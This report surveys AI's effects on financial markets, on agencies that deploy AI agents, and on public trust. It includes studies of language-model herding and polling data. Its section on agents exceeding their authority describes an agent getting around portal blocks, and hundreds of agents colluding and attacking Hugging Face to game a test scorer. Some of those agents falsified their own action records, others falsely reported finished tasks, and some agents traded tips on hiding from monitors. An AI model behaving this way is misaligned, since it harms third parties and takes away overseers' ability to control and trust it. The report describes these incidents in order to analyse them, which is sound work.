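The best-known precedent for automated feedback is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report that September by two US market regulators, a fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about US$4.1 billion. It used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

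High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Many other automated systems stopped trading because prices were moving strangely, which left fewer buyers. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices soon recovered most of their losses.

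A selling program involved in the 2010 flash crash used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity, but volume was high even as real buyers were disappearing. The program followed a fixed rule set by its users. It had not learned anything and had no goal of its own, so the crash is not evidence about misaligned AI. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, was later convicted in the US of manipulating the same futures market, and researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributed to the crash.

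### Do language models follow the herd?

Herding means ignoring your own information to follow the market. It differs from monoculture, in which traders separately make the same decision because they use the same model. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had 32 financial professionals trade an imaginary asset, but replaced the professionals with four language models.

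The asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In the first version of the game, the price already reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders should follow their own signals. In the second, there is only a 15% chance that news has arrived, and without news the asset stays worth 50. The price in this version responds too slowly to earlier trades, so copying them can be profitable.

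Hansen and Lee (2026) reported the results in slides for a conference at the Bank of Finland. The figures are shares of all decisions, and those for the models are averages across the four models.

| Version | Traders | Followed own signal | Made the same trade whatever the signal | Herded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Professionals | 46% | 19% | 5% |
| First | Language models | 61% | 9% | 0% |
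| Second | Professionals | 51% | 12% | 6% |
| Second | Language models | 97% | 0% | 0% |

The models never herded in either version. When they ignored their signals in the first version, they always traded against the crowd. This is encouraging, although the professionals did not herd much either.

The models avoided herding largely because they mistakenly failed to account for what earlier trades revealed. In one round of the second version, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it chose to sell. But the earlier purchases suggested that other traders had received good signals. Given those purchases, the asset was worth 83 on average even after a bad signal, so the model should have bought.

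A bank would want to correct this mistake so that its model earned more. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. No real bank can give its model such reliable instructions. The Bank of England's March record raises a similar concern that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may not consider the harm more volatile markets would do to everyone else.

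Herding isn't always harmful. If a bank is insolvent, depositors are right to follow others in withdrawing their money. But even justified herding can make prices overshoot or spread panic to sound banks.

Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as before. If every fund in a market had used the older model, this confusion would have made them all trade the wrong way at once, without any fund copying another.

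Hansen and Lee's experiment provides little evidence about monoculture, which they deliberately set aside. Each trader received its own private signal, whereas real funds often react to the same news. If those funds also use the same model, they will make the same trade even when each follows its own information.

Two other experiments from 2025 suggest that language models behave less erratically than people but more like one another. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models usually traded close to an asset's fundamental value, with few of the bubbles and crashes seen in human groups, and that their final portfolios were more similar than people's. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) also found less variety among language models than among people.

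Experiments from 2026 are less reassuring. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, language models showed strong human-like biases, which together produced familiar market-wide patterns, though changing the models' instructions could help stabilise the market. *Machine Spirits* found that markets of language models could behave in many different ways, which made it hard to predict whether a bubble would form. It also warned that models trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile.

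These conflicting results probably depend largely on each game's models, instructions and rules. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises, and neither are the results of the other studies.

According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), nobody has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress. If they do, a risk manager could underestimate the risk, because managers normally estimate correlations from ordinary days. In the example of 20 funds, if r is 0.2 on ordinary days and 0.8 in a crisis, the variance of the price error rises from 0.24s² to 0.81s², more than three times what the manager expected.

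### What regulators have seen and what they fear

In its March record, the Bank of England said it had found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI, such as language models and AI agents, for core trading and investment decisions or for deciding whom to lend to or insure. A major reason was that firms thought these systems were too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to justify the risk. By holding back adoption, this opacity has limited the danger to financial markets.

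The Bank expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, as firms planned to use more advanced AI. It told Members of Parliament in April that it was running simulations focused on herding that could amplify a selloff, Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The simulations explore a possible scenario rather than respond to herding the Bank has already observed among AI agents.

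The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 placed herding among the most commonly mentioned risks of generative AI in capital markets, according to slides by Hansen and Lee. The IMF also reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. This shows that some AI-driven funds trade often, but it does not show herding, because the funds may not be making the same trades.

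The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, warned in 2024 that widespread use of similar AI models could make markets move more closely together. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) explains that the board's October 2025 report looked at how authorities could monitor AI use and firms' reliance on a small number of suppliers. Firms with different models can still fail at the same time if those models run on the same cloud service.

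By August 2026 the Board's attention had moved towards other dangers. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the finance ministers of the G20 group of large economies that markets could fall in a disorderly way, particularly because of high valuations linked to AI investment and growing use of borrowed money to buy shares (summarised in A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026)). He also warned that increasingly autonomous AI systems could exploit computer security weaknesses and spread disruption through the financial system, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

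The Bank of England's November 2026 report similarly focused on AI as an investment. Milliken and Seers write in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest data-centre companies were on course to issue more than US$305 billion of debt in 2026. The Bank also cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to depend on a single provider.

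Shares in AI companies swung sharply in the weeks before the report. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank of England thought some hedge funds had amplified these swings by reducing their borrowing, with little effect on other markets so far. Investors were worried about the prospects of AI companies, which is a different problem from AI systems making bad trades.

The Bank's March record and the press accounts of its November report attribute no market disruption to AI trading decisions. The 2010 inquiry blamed automated selling, but the program responsible followed a fixed rule. The lack of an official finding against AI is weak evidence that it is safe, because firms have barely begun to use advanced models for core trading. Such a finding would also be hard to reach, because if many funds sold at once, investigators would need each fund's model, instructions and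 incoming data to tell whether the funds had copied one another, shared a faulty model or correctly understood the same bad news.

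## What happens when AI agents exceed their authority?

An AI agent with access to files, email or the internet may do something other than the job its owner gave it, whereas a trading model that misreads the news is still doing its assigned job.

### Access and authority

Suppose a benefits agency sets up an agent to book medical assessments. The agent needs people's addresses, so the agency gives it a password for the claims database, which also holds medical notes. If the agent reads the notes and moves people with weak claims to the back of the queue, it exceeds its authority, because the agency gave it access only to book appointments. This is true even though the agent bypassed no security barrier. It would also exceed its authority if it bypassed a barrier to reach files the password doesn't cover. Either way, the agency might never find out if the agent reports only that it booked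 the appointments.

Employees misuse access too. A police sergeant in Georgia, Nathan Van Buren, searched a licence-plate database for money. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the main federal law against computer intrusion, because his job entitled him to use the database. But his search broke department policy, and a police department can dismiss an officer. An agency can't punish an AI agent in any meaningful way, so it has to limit what the agent can access, check what it did, or hold the company behind it responsible.

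### Agents that reported work they had not done

Checking what an agent did is harder when the agent's own account is wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, a virtual computer, an email account and a place in a group chat, and could edit its own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

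The resulting eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. One agent was told to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking whether the sensitive information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, such as deleting confidential information that people could still access.

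If an AI agent at a benefits agency falsely reported that it had deleted a claimant's medical record, staff would assure her that the record was gone, and she would have no reason to complain. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 deletion requests and falsely reports success on 1% of them. A manager who reads only the reports would see no failures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, he would have to check about 300 requests against the database.

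Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out tasks such as sending email but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. An agent that can't tell whether it has succeeded may falsely report success without intending to deceive its owner.

The study was designed to find failures, so it gives no failure rate. The agents had few restrictions, and the researchers needed only one successful attempt to prove a weakness. Some attempts failed. For example, one agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. Much of the trouble came from agents obeying the wrong person, and the agents showed little independence. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone.

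### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent exceeded its authority without anybody urging it to. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then tried a portal that gives researchers aggregate figures from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

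The agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had seen patient records or deleted anything.

The table follows the case from the breach to the release of official documents. Most dates up to 19 September come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

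| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency running the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
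| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, rate its impact as "low" and take the portal offline |
| 17–18 September | The agency briefs its minister's advisers, then the minister |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
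| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review but does not publish the full review |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and text messages |

OpenAI therefore told the agency 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. Kwon told the hearing that the company wanted to understand the facts first. Its staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

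In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agrees that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This matters more than the delay, since the agency learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and chose to tell it.

The government was slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Organisations often keep a security weakness quiet until they have fixed it, but by then the portal had been offline for three days. The next day, an aide to the minister suggested informing the AI Safety Institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

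Early reassurances were also incomplete. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's dealings with other government websites appeared "entirely normal". He was right that the agent had obtained only public information from them, but it had tried to get more from at least one.

The direct harm was small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government still announced plans for a safety regulator and ordered a stocktake of weaknesses in its computer systems, due by March 2027. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards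 and criminal penalties*).

### The Hugging Face breach

The Medicare case involved one agent, but in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. The test's designers had not realised that some of the tasks were impossible.

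METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the test's automated scorer pass them anyway. One agent divided the work among others, which passed parts of it on. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

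METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Earlier accounts, including one in The Decoder, described them as stealing the test's solutions. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway. At least one called the activity malicious and refused.

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly expected the scorer to read them. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated. An institution that doubts an agent's report would normally check these records, so even falsification on this scale is serious.

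ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first disclosed, and that the models had also entered customers' systems at AI infrastructure services other than Hugging Face.

METR's investigation was more independent than a company report, but OpenAI set some of its limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 full records, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise.

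METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. Air accident investigators do not face this pressure because they do not depend on invitations from airlines.

### Other tests that reached outsiders

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In a UK AI Security Institute test reported in August, agents pressed a real software maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a program. Such pressure can have serious consequences even without a break-in. In 2024, somebody planted a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after apparently fake accounts had pressed its volunteer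 maintainer to share control.

That month, OpenAI published a post about the British test and another test run by the security company Irregular, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2026)). Irregular meant to cut its test off from the internet but accidentally left a connection open. The name it made up for a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

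### Who finds out, and when

OpenAI did not volunteer all of these episodes. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents traded advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, according to Fortune (2026).

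OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the report came out. Its officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to a Reuters article carried by Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company pointed out that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. That fairly explains why it didn't issue a public report, but a company doesn't need a standard to tell a website's moderators that its software is filling their pages.

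By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of old data for more incidents. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during training, which Kwon said had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Anthropic told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website, though outsiders cannot easily check either company's search.

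Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, since criminals can use agents too. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, listed unintended actions by agents as a new threat in its October report, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. But the advice leaves public bodies to pay for defences against companies' tests.

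The government has announced that it will make developers report such incidents. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out.

### Misaligned, overeager or badly contained?

Poor containment is the best explanation for the Irregular case. The model did what the testers wanted but to the wrong website, and a closed connection would have prevented the harm. Poor containment also explains how OpenAI's agents got from an isolated test to Hugging Face, but not why agents went ahead after acknowledging that the attack was outside their task. It explains little about the Medicare case, in which OpenAI had meant the agent to use the internet and the portal had rejected its requests.

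The Medicare agent looks more like an overeager researcher. It was looking for the kind of statistics OpenAI had requested, and it did not stop when the portal denied it access. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face also supports this reading. According to Fortune (2026), the agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and plenty of time.

Some of METR's findings are harder to explain as eagerness. Agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group, and they tried to falsify records. An overeager caseworker might open a file she has no right to see, but she would not usually forge the access log afterwards.

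Still, most of this behaviour was aimed at getting a passing score, which OpenAI used as a proxy for whether its models could complete the tasks. When a task was impossible, the agents could pass only by cheating. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Overeagerness and misalignment are therefore compatible explanations here, because the agents were eager to get the score rather than to complete the tasks as intended.

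A hidden objective that lasted beyond the test would be much more serious misalignment, and these incidents provide little evidence of one. To check for one, researchers could give the same agents solvable tasks and the same opportunities to misbehave. If the misbehaviour disappeared, the pressure to pass probably caused it. METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents by asking what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. An agency can restrict an agent's access without waiting for the answers.

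### From tests to ordinary service

The Medicare, Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK incidents all arose during tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the agents that agencies buy may behave better. Agents of Chaos studied agents in conditions closer to everyday use, with email accounts and instructions from several people, but its users were trying to cause trouble. None of this evidence shows how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use.

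OpenAI's figures allow a very rough estimate of the rate in its own tests and training. It reviewed billions of runs, but even if it had reviewed only one billion, 100 affected organisations would be one for every ten million runs. At that rate, an agency whose agents performed 1,000 tasks a day would expect to affect an outside organisation about once in 27 years, while a company whose agents performed ten million tasks a day would expect to do so daily. The real rate of misbehaviour could be much higher, because the search was unfinished and the case of a single victim, Hugging Face, involved about 700 agents.

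How often agents exceed their authority would depend partly on the work. Public agencies often set targets that their staff can't meet. If a manager orders caseworkers to clear a six-month backlog by Friday, they will tell him it is impossible. An agent with the same order and permission to close files might report the backlog cleared after closing cases that no one had resolved.

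## Is AI lowering public trust?

If an AI agent at a benefits agency wrongly closes a woman's case, she may lose trust in the software, the company that made it, the agency, or every official letter she gets from then on. Pollsters have asked about all of these, mostly in the United States, and the answers have not followed the same trend.

### What has changed in the polls

Between 29 July and 10 August 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,036 American adults for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI was "reliable and factual". In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 21% of 1,397 adults thought they could trust AI information most or almost all of the time. In February, YouGov found that 35% trusted AI at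 least a fair amount.

These results differ at least partly because the questions set different standards. If AP-NORC's figure included people who were "somewhat" confident, it would be 50%. It is safer to compare each question with its own earlier results, as the table does. The table also draws on an October Reuters/Ipsos poll of voters and a January Fox News poll, which appears in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figures on trust in the federal government come from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, as cited in Gordon's *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (2026).

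| Subject | Answer | Earlier | 2026 | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Extremely or very confident that its information is reliable | 5% (2024) | 9% | AP-NORC |
| AI | Will do more to hurt society than to help it | 44% (2025) | 52% | AP-NORC |
| AI | Will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (2025) | 55% | Quinnipiac |
| AI | Could get out of control | about the same (2025) | 62% | Reuters/Ipsos |
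| Government | Confident that it can regulate AI properly | 39% (2023) | 36% | Fox News |
| Government | Trust the federal government | 33% (2025) | 27% | Partnership for Public Service |
| Information | Easy to know whether it is true | 36% (2024) | 37% | AP-NORC |

Americans have become slightly more confident in the information they get from AI, but they expect it to do more harm. These views are compatible because more reliable AI can make some worries worse. For example, the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks.

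In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37% to 51% in a year. People view AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally.

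The share of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control had hardly moved since August 2025, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and entered Australia's Medicare portal in that time. The share of people who think AI is developing too fast was 59% in the January Fox News poll and 64% in a second AP-NORC poll in the autumn, but this may not be a real rise because Fox polled voters and AP-NORC polled all adults. Many people had been worried for years, so an escaped agent may simply have confirmed what they already believed. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down in July 2023, although the think tank that commissioned the poll favours caution.

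### Whom people trust to use AI

Americans trust the federal government less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scored each group by subtracting the share of Americans who said it could not be trusted to use AI responsibly from the share who said it could. AI companies scored −14, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28. Answers depended heavily on income. AI companies scored +11 among people earning at least US$100,000 and −22 among those earning under US$50,000.

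The government's score does not show that AI has damaged its reputation, because people who distrust the government in general will probably also distrust its handling of AI. To measure AI's effect on trust, a pollster would have to ask some people about an agency's decisions and others about the same decisions made with AI.

In the 2023 poll, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Many people want the government to regulate it but doubt that the government will do the job well. In the ABC poll, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 49% trusted neither party to handle it.

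Confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a study of 17 countries that the accounting firm KPMG published in 2023, 86% of people in China and 70% in India had confidence in their government to do this, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. Some people in China may have been reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster.

A commentary in IPS Journal argues that people who trust their institutions are more willing to accept AI. It points to South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are more excited about AI than Americans are. In the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, at least half of respondents in each of the four countries trusted the government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. If the commentary is correct, distrust of government is causing some of the distrust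 of AI, which is the reverse of the effect most critics worry about. A comparison of countries cannot establish this, because the countries also differ in many other ways.

### What happens when someone admits using AI

Experiments are better evidence of cause than comparisons between countries. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025), tests whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, summarises their 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

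Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when AI use was disclosed in gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked the result. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves, and it fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use.

These results give agencies an incentive to hide their use of AI. Suppose that admitting it lowers trust in an agency by 16 points and being exposed lowers trust by 30 (the second figure is invented). An agency that cared only about its reputation would then stay silent whenever it put the chance of exposure below about 53% (16/30), because its expected loss of trust would be smaller than if it disclosed. Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o only in the corrected version of its report.

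It can be reasonable to trust people less after they disclose using AI. A student may care whether her professor read her essay, just as a patient may care that a drug company paid her doctor. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher, quotes a similar comparison between disclosing AI use and declaring a conflict of interest. An honest disclosure can lower trust by correcting a false assumption. The loss of trust may shrink as AI becomes ordinary, though Schilke and Reimann say in a University of Arizona piece that this is unclear.

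In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked people in Germany to judge different ways of setting the European Union's budget. Some participants read that politicians decided alone, others that an AI system decided alone, and others that the two decided together. People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic, but rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly. The scenario was hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how people would react after losing money because of an AI system's mistake.

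Quinnipiac's respondents also preferred a combination of AI and human judgment. When asked to imagine an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both the tool and a human to read their scans, while 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the tool. An agency could therefore make its decisions more acceptable by adding a human reviewer, even if the reviewer missed most of the errors.

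### Calling real evidence fake

AI can also affect trust without anybody using it. Once people know that software can fabricate a quotation or a video, a politician can dismiss a true story as fake. Researchers call the politician's benefit the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician and then saw different responses. In some, the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of this claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another rallied supporters against the politician's opponents.

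Both versions increased support for the politician among people of different parties, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. Schiff and colleagues found that they worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

The result for video may be out of date, because Schiff and colleagues had finished these experiments by 2023 and AI video has become much more convincing since. In Quinnipiac's poll, 28% of adults said they had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. People who have made that mistake may be more likely to believe a minister who claims that a genuine recording of her is fake.

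The false claims did not lower general trust in the media. Trust surveys could therefore miss a decline in the press's ability to hold politicians to account, because voters could excuse a guilty politician while reporting as much trust in newspapers as before.

Fake videos themselves might still lower trust. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain different edits of a fake video of Barack Obama, some of which hid that it was fake. The deceptive edits left more people uncertain than fooled, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. The experiment used one famous video, so it cannot show how seeing fakes every week affects trust.

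Answers to AP-NORC's long-running question give no clear sign that fakes have already made it much harder to judge information. The share of Americans who find it easy to know whether information is true was 31% in 2019, 41% in 2020 and 37% in 2026. For election information, the share fell from 38% in 2024 to 30% in 2026. AI may have contributed, but people also found it harder to learn how to register to vote, which has little to do with fakes. People may also have paid less attention in 2026, because that survey came before midterms and the 2024 survey came before a presidential election.

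These questions also depend on people knowing their own limits. Someone who believes every fake will find it easy to know what is true.

### Why nobody can blame AI for the fall in trust

American trust in government was low long before language models. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) collects polls going back to 1958, when 73% of Americans trusted the government in Washington always or most of the time. That share began to fall during the Vietnam War and kept falling through Watergate and the economic troubles of the 1970s. It recovered in the late 1990s as the economy grew, rose sharply after the attacks of September 2001, and fell again with the Iraq War and the financial crisis. It was 17% in March 2019, before ChatGPT was released, and 17% again in September 2025.

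Recent changes mostly follow party politics. Between May 2024 and September 2025, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican it rose from 11% to 26%. If the two groups are about equal in size, the average change is

(−26 + 15) / 2 = −5.5 points,

which is close to the actual fall of 5 points, from 22% to 17%. Anyone who blames AI for that fall has to explain why Republicans, who were living with the same AI, came to trust the government more.

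AP-NORC's figures show the same pattern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while among Republicans it rose from 26% to 49%. Independents are a better test of AI's effect, because a change of president affects their loyalties less. The share among independents went from 37% to 41%, a change within the polls' margin of error. If AI had badly damaged trust in federal agencies in those two years, independents' trust would probably have fallen somewhat.

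People also have other reasons for distrust. Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026) reports that this share rose ten points within a year, which it attributes mostly to Democrats. The fall in trust from 33% to 27% in the Partnership for Public Service's surveys may be due more to Republicans. The Partnership's 2025 survey found that trust had risen most among Republicans, and in April 2026 it called their declining approval the most meaningful shift in opinion about how the government was run.

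None of this rules out a small effect. AI might have lowered trust in the government by a point or two across all parties, with much larger partisan swings obscuring the change. Even without those swings, a national poll could easily miss a drop that small. Each AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 4.1 points, so a comparison of two has a margin of about 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points.

A better study would compare places. Suppose trust in the benefits agency falls from 40% to 36% in towns where its office adopts an AI system, and from 40% to 38% in similar towns where the office does not. AI's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

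(36 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −2 points.

This assumes that trust would have changed equally in both sets of towns without AI. Researchers would need to interview about 18,500 people in each set of towns before the change, and the same number afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with ordinary random samples.

Researchers would need far fewer interviews if they surveyed only claimants. If one resident in ten deals with the agency, and only those people lose trust, a 2-point drop in trust across the town is a 20-point drop among claimants. Fewer than 200 interviews in each group at each stage would then be enough to detect it. Interviewing the victims of a scandal such as Robodebt would have the same advantage over a national survey.

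### Trusting AI too much

An agency might try to fix low trust by persuading people to trust its software more. This would do harm if the software did not deserve that trust.

Suppose two towns use a chatbot that answers questions about housing law correctly 90% of the time. People in the first town believe 80% of its answers, whether right or wrong. People in the second check more often, and believe 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. For every 100 answers:

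| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers believed | 72 | 54 |
| Wrong answers believed | 8 | 1 |
| All answers believed | 80 | 55 |

A survey would show much more trust in the first town. But the second town avoids seven mistakes by giving up 18 useful answers, which is worthwhile if a mistake does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. A mistake about an eviction could easily be that harmful, while one about library opening hours would not be.

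Only 20% of Americans in AP-NORC's survey found it easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Yet 22% got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a week, although only 7% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots as a source of it. As with the benefits agency's online portal, use is not a sign of trust. People may also overrate their own judgment. In Quinnipiac's poll, 56% were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI fake, and 28% said they had shared a fake by mistake, a figure that leaves out anyone who never found out. Still, 62% in the ABC poll thought there was a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

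New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023, gave residents and businesses official guidance that was sometimes illegal to follow. Gordon recounts that it reportedly told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. The city had taken the chatbot down by September 2026. A landlord who trusted it might have unlawfully turned away a family, and if the family had asked the same chatbot, they might have believed they had no grounds to complain.

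## Could the damage become permanent?

New York City could take down its faulty chatbot, but the damage could become permanent at an institution that had relied on AI for decades. The institution might have no staff left who could do the work, and the public might no longer have the power to make it change.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could reach this point. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people step by step, without any sudden takeover. The argument makes six claims:

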